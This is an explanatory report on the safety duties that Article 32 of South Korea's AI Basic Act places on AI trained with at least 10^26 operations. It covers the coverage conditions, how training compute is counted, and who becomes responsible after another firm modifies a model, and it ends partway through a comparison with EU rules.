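# Safety duties for the largest AI models under South Korea's AI Basic Act

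## What are the safety duties for the largest models, and where do they sit in Korean law?

South Korea's AI Basic Act supports the country's AI industry and sets duties for businesses that supply AI. Its full English name is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. It came into force on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry") administers it. Much of the Act promotes the industry through measures on research, training data, data centres and help for small firms. The duties are in Articles 31 to 36, in the fourth of its six chapters. Article 32 applies to AI trained with a very large amount of computation, currently at least 10^26 operations.

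### What Article 32 requires, and of whom

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reproduces the article's three paragraphs in English. Under the first, an "AI business operator" whose system reaches the computation threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's life cycle. The operator must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents. The second paragraph requires the operator to submit the results to the minister, and the third requires the minister to publish the detailed methods.

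A company with a very large AI system must identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm from that system, from design to retirement. It must also have people and procedures ready for accidents, and show the government what it has done. Article 32 does not require a licence or approval before release. The Act also does not ban any AI practice outright, which Park notes as a difference from the European Union's AI Act.

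An AI business operator is a company, individual or public body that does business in the AI industry as a developer or a deployer. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary from a Seoul law firm, a developer develops and provides AI, while a deployer provides products or services using AI from a developer. People and firms that only receive these products or services are "users", and the Act places no duties on them.

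The word "deployer" can mislead readers who know the European law. If one firm builds hiring software, a second resells it, and a third uses it to choose among job applicants, EU law treats the third firm as the deployer and gives it duties. Park, a law professor in Seoul who has pressed for amendments to the Act, explains that the Korean ministry treats the third firm as a user and counts only the first two as operators. Park finds this reading hard to reconcile with the statute's wording. The dispute matters less for Article 32 because the ministry assigns the safety duties to developers, although the article refers only to the AI business operator.

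Park traces the article to two AI safety statements that governments adopted at international summits, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul Declaration of 2024, and in part to SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on frontier AI. The ministry has described the article as a precaution. In ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that it prepares for the sudden arrival of superintelligence-level AI, and that no AI trained with about 10^26 operations yet existed. Estimates that Park cites but calls speculative already put a few American models above that total.

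### How large is 10^26 operations?

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for very large and very small values. Training an AI model takes a huge number of these operations, which gradually adjust the numbers inside the model. The threshold of 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take about 29 days. Article 32 treats a smaller machine running for a long time the same as a larger one running briefly if both reach the same total.

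The threshold is a total amount of computation, since the statute refers to the "cumulative amount of computation for learning". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly describes it as a cumulative compute of at least 10^26 operations. Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview for the Stimson Center in Washington, mistakenly describes it as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*, which is a speed.

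The abbreviation is easy to misread because "FLOPs" is the plural of FLOP, while "FLOPS" usually means operations per second. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026) uses "FLOPS" in a sentence that correctly refers to cumulative computation. Reaching 10^26 operations per second would take a hundred million of the supercomputers in the example above, all running at once. If the threshold were a speed, Article 32 would cover nobody, and it would regulate hardware instead of the training of a model.

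### The three regulatory tracks

Article 32 contains one of the Act's three sets of duties, and the other two affect far more businesses. The last column of the table follows Park's account of how the ministry allocates the duties.

| Track | Articles | What triggers it | Main duties | Who carries them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 31 | Generative AI or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the product runs on such AI; label generated output; mark deepfakes so that users can clearly recognise them | Deployers |
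| High-impact AI | 33–35 | Use in a listed sensitive area, with a possible significant effect on life, safety or rights | Check whether the AI is high-impact; run plans for risk management, explanation and user protection; provide human oversight; keep records; make efforts to assess the effect on fundamental rights | Developers and deployers, depending on the duty |
| Safety | 32 | Training computation of at least 10^26 operations, plus two further conditions | Manage risks across the life cycle; run a system for safety incidents; submit the results to the ministry | Developers |

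Generative AI, in the first row, is AI that produces content such as text, images or video. High-impact AI has a longer definition. According to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, it means AI systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that businesses use in certain areas. The Act lists ten:

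- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils up to secondary school

A presidential decree can add others. The ministry interprets the category narrowly. According to Park, it thinks few current uses qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which don't need a human ready to take over.

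High-impact AI is easy to confuse with "high-performance AI", a common label for AI above the computation threshold, which is also called frontier AI or large-scale AI. Whether a system is high-impact depends on what it is for, whereas Article 32 starts from how much computation was used to train it. A small program that screens loan applications can therefore be high-impact even if a giant general-purpose chatbot is not. The wording overlaps because one of the two further conditions for Article 32 also concerns effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights, but that condition has no list of sectors.

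A business can also fall under several tracks at once, and complying with one does not satisfy the others. Shin & Kim give the example of a company that develops generative AI and uses it to offer loan screening. The company is both developer and deployer, and its service is both generative and high-impact. If the underlying model also met the conditions of Article 32, the company would have to label output, carry out the plans required for high-impact AI and submit its safety results.

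Most Korean companies will only deal with the first two tracks. At a briefing before the Act took effect, the ministry estimated that the Act would cover about 1,800 of some 2,500 Korean AI companies, SBS reported in *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥*. Companies' questions since then have mainly been about labels. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that 212 of the 461 online enquiries to the ministry's help desk by September 2026 were about transparency.

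### Four levels of rule

A company needs the subordinate rules, as well as Article 32, to determine whether it is covered and what it must file. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a guide to the first drafts by the American law firm Baker Botts, gives the order as Act, enforcement decree, notices, and guidelines.

The Act, which the National Assembly passed, creates the duties and makes cumulative training computation the measure that triggers them. It contains no number.

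Article 24 of the enforcement decree, a presidential decree, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds the two further conditions, which concern state-of-the-art technology and the breadth and gravity of the risk. Because the threshold is set by decree, the government can change it without a new vote in the Assembly. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes both the decree and the guidelines as "interpretive rather than legally binding", but the decree is binding law and only the guidelines fit that description.

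The ministry's notice, or *gosi*, comes next. The draft safety notice would define "risk" and "safety incident", determine how to count computation and who is responsible for a modified system, and set deadlines for reporting incidents. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, treats the notice as binding in comments that ask the ministry to postpone it (BSA, 2026). The alliance has an interest in delay, but the Act supports its reading. Article 32 requires the minister to determine the methods and does not limit their legal force. The parallel clause for high-impact AI, in Article 34, provides only that the minister "may recommend" compliance with the published details.

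The guideline comes last and is not binding. The ministry and the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body, issued the AI Safety Assurance Guideline on 22 January 2026. The draft that Baker Botts reviewed contained methods, examples and forms, including three ways of measuring training computation. A company that follows the guideline has some evidence of good faith, though Park points out that courts are not bound by the ministry's guidelines when they interpret the law. BSA complains that the draft notice does not explain how it relates to the guideline.

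A company that meets the conditions has owed the Article 32 duties since January 2026, because the Act and the decree are both in force, but it has had only non-binding guidance on how to perform them. This has had little effect so far, since the ministry is holding back most investigations and fines for at least the first year.

### From the vote to the draft safety notice

The Act had a long prehistory. Park counts eleven bills in the Assembly of 2020 to 2024, all of which lapsed, and nineteen more in the next one, which a committee merged into a single text in November 2024. The main dates since then are these:

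- **26 December 2024.** The National Assembly passes the Act.
- **21 January 2025.** The government promulgates it as Act No. 20676, with a year to prepare.
- **8 September 2025.** The ministry releases the first draft of the enforcement decree. Drafts of the notices and guidelines follow on 17 September.
- **12 November 2025.** A revised draft of the decree begins its formal 40-day consultation.
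- **22 January 2026.** The Act and the decree enter into force, and the ministry publishes the safety guideline.
- **Summer 2026.** The ministry consults on a new draft of the safety notice. BSA dates its comments 24 August.

The Assembly revised the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect, and the ministry later proposed changes to the decree for 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the decree changes as a measure to strengthen industrial promotion, with new provisions on public procurement and on groups who have difficulty using AI. The threshold appears unchanged, since BSA's August comments still give 10^26 as the current figure.

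The September 2025 draft of the safety notice gave an operator seven days to report a serious incident, while the 2026 draft gives 24 hours for a first report. Commentary from 2025 is therefore an unreliable guide to the current proposal.

No final text of the notice had been found by 7 October 2026. The latest firm evidence of its status is a submission in which BSA calls it a draft and asks the ministry to wait until an expert group that began work in March has finished reviewing the Act. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has adopted the notice since August, and with what changes, so its provisions are best read as proposals.

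## Which AI systems are covered?

Article 32 applies only to AI that meets three conditions at once. The test is in Article 24 of the enforcement decree, which the President signed on 21 January 2026 as Presidential Decree No. 36053, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the trade group's comments on the draft safety notice, restates the conditions:

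1. The AI's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. The operator has built the AI, and runs it, with state-of-the-art technology.
3. The AI carries a risk of broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Eichen confirms that all three conditions must be met, and ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the ministry announced the same. Some summaries make the law seem broader than it is. Cooley mentions only the compute condition, and the US International Trade Administration introduces the three with "such as", as if they were examples. BSA itself writes at one point that AI above the compute threshold is covered. The confusion may arise because the Act names only training compute.

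Some AI falls outside the Act whether or not it meets the test. The November 2025 draft of the decree addressed an exclusion for AI used solely for national defence or national security, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company that trains a very large model and keeps it for its own research also appears to have no duties under the Act, because a company counts as a developer only if it provides AI as well as developing it.

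### Where the figure came from

The ministry took the figure from abroad. In the November release, it said it had considered advances in AI technology and foreign regulation, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". An annex lists the thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10^25) and California's Frontier AI Transparency Act (10^26). The ministry adopted the higher one and gave no technical reason. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* presents a technical threshold as the difference between Korea and the EU, but the EU has one too.

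The American figure dates from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order required companies to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This threshold was provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace it with its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day before South Korea promulgated the AI Basic Act.

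Korea's 10^26 threshold most likely goes back to the revoked order, either directly or through the California bills that borrowed from it. California's law cannot be the original source, because Lee describes the September 2025 draft of the Korean decree as already using 10^26, and California's governor signed the law three weeks after that draft came out. The order used the number to decide who had to send the government information, while Korea uses it to help decide who must run a risk management system.

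### What changed between the drafts

The compute figure stayed the same from September 2025 to the final decree. The two added conditions moved from one document to another, and the second condition appears to have become shorter.

In the September package, the draft decree gave the compute figure, and Article 3(2) of the first draft safety notice set out the other two conditions in detail. According to the wording quoted in BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령 (안)에 관한 의견서* (2025), the AI had to use the most advanced of the AI technologies "currently" found in AI systems and carry a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* also mentions both conditions in the September rules, but joins them with "as well as", which could suggest two separate groups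 of systems. In BSA's account, both conditions apply on top of the compute threshold.

The November draft of the decree referred to the two elements in general terms. According to the ministry's annex, Article 23 of that draft added the level of technology and the degree of risk as factors even for AI above the threshold. The detailed wording, which BSA cited in December, was still in the draft notice. In *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, Yoo (2025) reported on 24 December that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted, although the safety duties had been one of the main subjects of public comment.

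In its 2026 comments, BSA attributes all three conditions to the decree. Being in the decree makes the two limits more secure for companies, because a minister can change a notice alone, while a presidential decree has to go through the cabinet. The third condition reads the same in both sets of comments, but BSA now gives the second only as "state-of-the-art AI technology", without the comparison to technology currently in use. The government has since approved the industrial-promotion changes to the decree, as MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reported on 14 July.

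### State-of-the-art technology

The comparison in the September draft notice is the most specific official wording on this condition, but it contains no benchmark score, list of techniques or date.

A developer could read it as referring to AI that is among the most capable available, or to AI built with the newest methods, however well it performs. The word "technology" supports the second reading, but the ministry's stated purpose of preparing for superintelligence-level AI supports the first, since a mediocre model trained with the newest methods has little to do with that purpose.

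The date of the comparison matters just as much. If the developer compares its AI with others on the day of release, a model that qualifies then will qualify for good. If the comparison is continuous, as the word "currently" suggested, a model can drop out when better ones appear. Then, as chips become cheaper and more companies pass 10^26, ordinary models would fall outside Article 32 without the change to the decree that the fixed number alone would require.

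### Broad and serious risk

For an AI system to be covered, its effects must be both broad and serious. This excludes a diagnostic error that kills three patients in one hospital, which is not broad enough, and millions of slightly clumsy translations, which are not serious enough.

The reference to fundamental rights does little to narrow the condition. BSA's 2026 comments point out that the rights in Articles 10 to 37 of the Korean Constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, expression and property. Most large-scale harm affects at least one of these. The condition's scope therefore depends mainly on the words "broad" and "serious", and the decree's condition, as BSA restates it, has no numbers for either.

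It is also unclear whether the third condition requires a risk to all of life, physical safety and fundamental rights, or to any one of them. The condition joins them with "and", whereas the 2026 draft notice defines "risk" as possible harm to life, physical safety *or* fundamental rights. On a strict reading of "and", a model that makes it easy to track the private lives of millions of people but threatens nobody physically would not meet the condition. Eichen paraphrases the condition with "or", and ZDNet Korea mentions only fundamental rights, so neither seems to have taken the strict reading. Both readings give the same result when a model threatens life, because the ministry counts the rights to life and health among the fundamental rights.

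It is unclear whether a developer may count its own safeguards when assessing whether Article 32 covers its model. Suppose a model could help someone design a dangerous virus but almost always refuses. Its developer could argue that the remaining risk is too small for the article to apply. That reading would exempt companies that had already done much of what the article requires, and the ministry would never see whether their safeguards worked. It makes more sense to judge the risk before safeguards and treat the safeguards as part of compliance, but nothing in the wording BSA quotes requires this.

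### Who decides?

Developers first judge for themselves whether an AI meets the criteria. According to Eichen, they must submit their documents within three months of making that determination. Eichen gives no date by which they must make it, so a slow or reluctant company could delay its deadline by putting off the determination.

The ministry can later check whether a system is covered. Article 40 of the Act allows it to demand documents or investigate when it suspects a breach of Article 32. A complaint can be enough to start an investigation, which BSA objected to in its 2025 comments. According to Eichen, the ministry can also issue corrective orders. ZDNet Korea reports that during the grace period the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or grave human rights violations.

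An operator that is unsure whether its system is high-impact AI can ask the ministry to confirm. Under the November draft, the ministry normally had 30 days to answer and could extend that once by another 30 days. Eichen describes the answer as administrative guidance that does not bind a court.

Neither Eichen nor the ministry's release describes a similar procedure for Article 32, and it is unconfirmed whether one exists. In December 2025, BSA asked for a procedure that would let developers submit test results and technical documents showing that a model poses no risk of broad and serious harm. Under the final decree, a company can still argue this, because an AI without such a risk does not meet the third condition, but making the argument does not give the company an official answer to rely on.

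Companies can get informal advice, confidentially and anonymously, from the ministry's support desk. The safety guideline of January 2026 also covers how to determine whether Article 32 applies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. But a company that relies on the second or third condition to stay outside the article still bears the risk of being wrong.

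### A model or a system?

An AI model is the trained core, such as a large language model. An AI system is a product or service that combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface, a search tool or content filters. BSA argues in both sets of comments that the rules do not make clear whether the model or the system has to meet the test, and asks the ministry to apply the test to the model.

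Descriptions of the law differ on whether the safety duties apply to AI systems or models. The ministry's release, Cooley and the International Trade Administration refer to systems, while ZDNet Korea refers to models. Eichen uses both words in one sentence, describing a "model" as subject to the duties because of the compute used to train the "system".

BSA's best argument is that training compute is a property of the model. A company performs the 10^26 operations once, when it trains the model, and building a translation app on top adds almost nothing to that total. BSA notes that one language model can be used in hundreds of systems, including translation apps, chatbots and coding tools. If the test applies to systems, they all have the same compute total and meet the first condition. Someone must then apply the other two conditions to each product. The chatbot might qualify while the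 translation app does not, even though both run the same model.

If the test applies to each product, the number of risk assessments and submissions could run into the hundreds. The ministry's decision to give the duties to developers reduces that number, because a firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not normally take them on. But a company that trains a model and sells fifty products based on it would still need an assessment and a submission for each product. If the test applies to the model instead, that company needs only one of each.

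The case for testing systems rather than models rests partly on the third condition. A model on a server harms nobody until someone gives it users, tools or access to other computers, and those belong to the system. The phrase "built and operated" also describes a running service better than it describes a model. A regulator that looked only at the model could miss a danger that the product creates, for example by letting a chatbot control industrial equipment.

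Applying the threshold to whole systems could also cover products in which no single model reaches it. Suppose a product combines three models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. None of the models reaches the threshold, so the product meets the first condition only if the threshold applies to systems and the models' training operations are added together.

Besides OpenAI and Microsoft, BSA represents many companies that mainly sell business software, such as Salesforce and Zoom. Those software sellers would be protected most if coverage depended on the model rather than the system. BSA's position is at least consistent, since it wants the duties for high-impact AI, which depend on how the AI is used, to apply to systems and not to models.

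The simplest workable arrangement would be to apply the compute threshold to the model and judge the risk across the products in which the developer expects people to use it. That would keep a single submission while accounting for what the products do. BSA expects the expert group reviewing the Act to consider the choice between model and system.

### Three invented cases

Suppose first that a company offers a general-purpose model with millions of users, trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and that newer models have clearly overtaken it. It will always meet the first condition, because its training total is five times the threshold and cannot fall. It probably meets the third as well, because it can still cause harm even though better models exist.

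It is unclear whether the model still meets the second condition. If the comparison is with today's most capable AI, the model no longer qualifies and the company can stop complying with Article 32. If the model only had to be built with the best technology of its time, it remains covered. The company could cite the word "currently" in the September draft to support the first reading. The ministry could reply that the article requires risk management throughout the AI's life cycle, which would make little sense if the duty ended when a competitor released something better. A cautious company would keep complying until the ministry told it otherwise.

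A more efficient training method might produce a highly capable model with only 3 × 10^25 operations. Article 32 would not apply to that model, even if it outperformed every larger one and experts considered it dangerous, because it would have used only 30 per cent of the required compute. The other two conditions can only exclude AI that has passed the compute threshold. The model would still exceed the EU's figure of 10^25. Its developer would have to keep track of any further training, since another 7 × 10^25 operations would bring the model to the Korean threshold if all of them counted.

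The last case is a scientific model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that only a few research laboratories use. It meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second may depend on which models it is compared with, because it could be the best model in its field and still lag behind general models in most respects. The September wording does not distinguish between fields.

The third condition depends on what the model can do. It is hard to imagine a model that predicts the properties of new alloys causing broad and serious harm to people, so its developer has a good argument that Article 32 does not apply. A model that designs proteins could meet the condition even with the same small number of users, because "broad" describes the harm rather than the number of users, and a single laboratory could in principle produce something that spreads.

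The choice between model and system matters here too. The protein developer may allow only vetted laboratories to use its service and may block certain requests. The service might therefore not carry a broad risk if it is judged as a system, but an assessment of the model has to include what someone could do with a stolen copy. The 2023 American order partly addressed this problem with a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the order's general one, whereas the Korean test has only a general threshold.

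## How is training compute counted, and who is responsible after a model is modified?

A company cannot tell whether its model has reached 10^26 operations until it decides which operations to count and how to estimate them. Article 3 of the draft safety notice contains a counting rule and determines who takes on the Article 32 duties when one company trains a model and another trains it further.

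### Two ways to estimate the total

For a language model, developers can start from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula uses *active* parameters because "mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token.

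Suppose a model has 500 billion active parameters and learns from 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This model is 10 per cent below the Korean threshold. If it has 2 trillion parameters in total, a developer that used that total would get 3.6 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model had passed the threshold.

The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another. These grow with the length of text the model handles at once, so the estimate is too low for a model that trains on very long documents. The formula also covers only the tokens the developer enters. The developer has to count the same text again for a second pass, and make separate estimates for abandoned runs and data preparation.

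The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose the same developer used 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 9 million seconds, or about 104 days:

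25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (9 × 10^6) = 9 × 10^25

Utilisation is the main source of error in this method. At 30 per cent the total would be 6.75 × 10^25, and at 50 per cent it would be 1.125 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Developers can also use the wrong peak speed. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains with 16-bit numbers but uses the 8-bit speed from the data sheet would roughly double its total. The method can also count too much, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory and the same cluster may run tests between training sessions.

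The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on both methods. The Commission considers the total "reasonably straightforward" for providers to estimate, but an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Developers can estimate it fairly easily because they know how many chips they used and for how long, while outsiders often have to guess most of the inputs. Even a developer can get a total above 10^26 with one method and below it with the other, and the clauses of the Korean draft that BSA quotes do not specify which total counts.

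### Which operations count?

Article 3(2) of the draft starts by counting "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", according to the English version of BSA's August comments (BSA, 2026). Data pre-processing means cleaning, filtering and formatting the training data. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller set of examples, that adapts a finished model to a task or style.

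As an exception, the total may leave out operations that made no "substantial contribution" to improving what the AI can do. BSA objects that the draft does not define this term. The word "may" also leaves unclear who decides whether the exception applies and who has to prove it. Operators judge for themselves whether Article 32 covers them, so they would presumably decide first. An operator just above the threshold has an obvious reason to use the exception generously.

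The English text uses "capabilities", but BSA's Korean text uses *seongneung*, which is closer to "performance". The difference could matter for safety training. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does not improve its performance on most tests, so a developer could argue that the operations used for this training fall under the exception. That would be sensible, because making a model safer should not bring its developer closer to regulation.

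Failed runs are the easiest case. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations on a run that fails, discards the result, and starts again, using another 8 × 10^25 to finish the model. The broad rule alone gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26. With the exception, the total is 8 × 10^25, because the finished model contains nothing from the failed run. The developer did learn which settings to avoid, but if that counted as a substantial contribution, the exception would exclude very little. If the developer instead restarts from a copy saved halfway through the failed run, the operations before that copy was saved should count, because they shaped the final model.

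Synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model, is a harder case. Writing a token takes only about two operations per active parameter, because the model's parameters aren't being updated. A model with 500 billion active parameters would therefore use 10^25 operations to write 10 trillion tokens. If the developer then spends 9.5 × 10^25 operations on training, the total is under the threshold unless the operations used to write the synthetic data are counted, which would bring it to 1.05 × 10^26.

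Generating synthetic data is clearly related to training, though it is not quite "pre-processing", and a developer would not pay for it unless it improved the model. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act expressly includes synthetic data generation in training compute. It is less certain whether rejected drafts count. If a developer generates ten answers to each question and keeps the best, the other nine never reach the new model, but the kept answer is useful because it was selected from all ten. It therefore seems better to count them all. If the developer downloads synthetic data published by someone else, it probably cannot know how much computation went into it.

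In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This is training on any reading, so the difficulty is in estimating the compute. The operations used to generate the attempts should count, because the model learns from those attempts. Suppose a model with 500 billion active parameters has already used 7 × 10^25 operations. Generating 20 trillion tokens of attempts takes another 2 × 10^25, and using 5 trillion of those tokens to adjust the parameters takes 1.5 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. A developer that applied the usual formula only to the 5 trillion tokens would get a total of 8.5 × 10^25 and conclude that Article 32 did not apply.

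The rule has a gap when it comes to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 2 × 10^25. If the teacher's training counts towards the student's total, even a small model for a phone could be over the threshold. If it doesn't, a student that is almost as capable as its teacher can stay far below the threshold.

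The exception does not cover the teacher's training, because that training plainly contributed to the student's performance. But Article 32 refers to computation for learning, and the most natural reading is that the operations used to train the teacher count toward the teacher's total, not the student's. The student's total would then include its own training and the operations the teacher used to write answers for it. This is also the only workable reading when the teacher belongs to another company that keeps its figures secret.

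Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the parameters of two versions of the same base. Merging takes very little computation. Suppose the base took 5 × 10^25 operations and two teams each added 10^25. Each version then has a total of 6 × 10^25, and adding the two gives 1.2 × 10^26, which counts the base twice. The sensible total is 7 × 10^25, the number of operations the developer actually performed. If the two models had no shared base, adding their totals would not count anything twice.

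### When does a second company become responsible?

According to BSA, the draft gives the Article 32 duties to the developer of a covered AI and, under Article 3(1)(2), gives them in full to any AI business operator that turns an uncovered AI into a covered one through a "substantial modification".

A deployer that only writes instructions for someone else's model, connects it to a search tool or filters its answers does not normally take on the safety duties, because none of this involves training. A deployer that trains the model further may acquire them. It then differs little from a developer, because it is developing AI as well as providing it.

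Article 32 does not cover the model in the first example, whatever its risks, because Firm A trained it with only 9 × 10^25 operations. Suppose Firm B obtains a copy and trains it on another 5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If the modified model also meets the conditions on technology and risk, it is covered AI. Firm B then has all the Article 32 duties, while Firm A still has none.

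This depends on whether Firm B's modification is "substantial". It might be substantial because of its size, in which case the ministry would have to decide whether a sixth of the original training compute is enough. It might be substantial because it made the model much more capable or dangerous. Or any modification that brings an AI under the safety duties might be substantial for that reason alone. That last reading would make the word "substantial" redundant, and a company could take on all the duties by adding 0.1% to the training compute of a model just under the threshold.

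The counting exception can also change the result. Suppose 6 × 10^24 of Firm B's operations went into a failed run. Excluding them brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, so neither company has any duties. Firm B also needs Firm A's figure to calculate the total. If Firm A has published the model's active parameters and the number of training tokens, Firm B can use the formula. Otherwise, Firm B may not know whether the total reaches the threshold.

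If Firm B adds 6 × 10^24 operations and Firm C then adds the same amount, Firm C's work raises the total from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26. Firm C would be responsible, even though Firm B added just as much.

The clause has an odd result when the original model is already covered. Suppose Firm B uses a small amount of training to remove such a model's safeguards. As BSA describes the clause, Firm B does not acquire the duties, because it has not turned an uncovered AI into a covered one. Yet its version may be much more dangerous than the original. The original developer remains responsible for its own model, but it may never see the altered copy.

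A modification can also bring AI under Article 32 without much extra compute. The alloy model in the last section had passed 10^26 operations but probably posed no broad and serious risk. A firm could create that risk by retraining the model to design proteins, which might take very few operations. Article 3(1)(2), as BSA describes it, is broad enough to cover such retraining.

The separate rules for high-impact AI have a similar problem. According to BSA's comments of December 2025, the draft decree exempted a deployer from certain duties if the developer had already performed them and the deployer had not significantly changed the system's functions. A draft guideline treated a company that built a general-purpose model into its own system as having made such a change, and therefore as a developer. BSA objected that deployers inevitably adjust the systems they buy. If the ministry took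 the same approach to Article 32, a company might make a "substantial modification" without any training, although the result would still have to meet the three conditions.

### Is it fair to the second company?

BSA mainly objects that Firm B would be responsible for training it never saw. Article 32 requires risk management across the whole life cycle, including the stage when Firm A chose the data and trained the model. Fine-tuning Firm A's model does not give Firm B access to the model's training data, design, test results or known limitations. Firm B would still have to document everything, while Firm A, which has that information, would have no duties because its own model is below the threshold.

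BSA also warns that fine-tuning and continued training are routine, and that businesses need to know which of these activities could trigger the duties. BSA is right that a definition is missing, but the danger to ordinary businesses looks small. Fine-tuning Firm A's model on 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, and a company would have to do that more than 30,000 times to reach the threshold. Firm B's 1.5 × 10^25 operations would take the 25,000 chips in the earlier example about 17 days. It is reasonable to expect a company with that much hardware to follow the ministry's notices. The danger is greater if a base developer deliberately stops just short of 10^26, because its customers could then cross the threshold with much less additional training.

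BSA proposes to limit the modifier's duties to the risks that arise from its own modification, and asks that those risks not fall automatically on the base developer. Each request is reasonable alone, but together they leave a gap in the case that Article 3(1)(2) addresses. Suppose Firm A's model learned from its original data how to help someone make a dangerous virus, and Firm B's further training had nothing to do with biology. Firm B would not have to address the danger because it did not create it, and Firm A would not have to because its model used only 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The finished model would be above the threshold, but neither firm would owe the ministry an assessment of its most serious risk.

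An earlier proposal by CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, would leave an even larger gap. CCIA wanted the duties to apply only to base models above the threshold and to expressly exclude fine-tuned versions of them, so that regulation would not discourage companies from building on existing models. In the example, neither firm would have any duties, because Firm A's base model is below the threshold and Firm B's model is not a base model.

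In the same comments, CCIA argues that a deployer which substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use should count as the developer, because whoever controls the final application is best placed to manage its risks. The ministry could give the same reason for making Firm B responsible. Firm B decides whether to release the modified model and to whom, and it can test the model for dangerous abilities without seeing the original data. It can also insist on information from Firm A before buying or licensing the model.

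But testing has limits, and Firm A may refuse to provide the information. One remedy could be borrowed from the rules for high-impact AI. According to CCIA, the September 2025 draft of the decree let a deployer ask the developer for the information it needed and required the developer to cooperate. A similar duty for developers of base models would address much of BSA's complaint and still leave Firm B responsible for the finished product. The ministry could then excuse Firm B from documenting details of the original training that it had tried and failed to obtain.

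Some developers fine-tune models for customers on their own servers, using data the customers send. The customer chooses the data, but the developer performs the training computation and keeps the modified model. BSA's argument about knowledge and control could support holding either company responsible, and the clauses BSA quotes do not settle which of them made the modification.

### How do the EU and California treat later training?

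Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Firm B used one sixth, so it would not normally become a provider.

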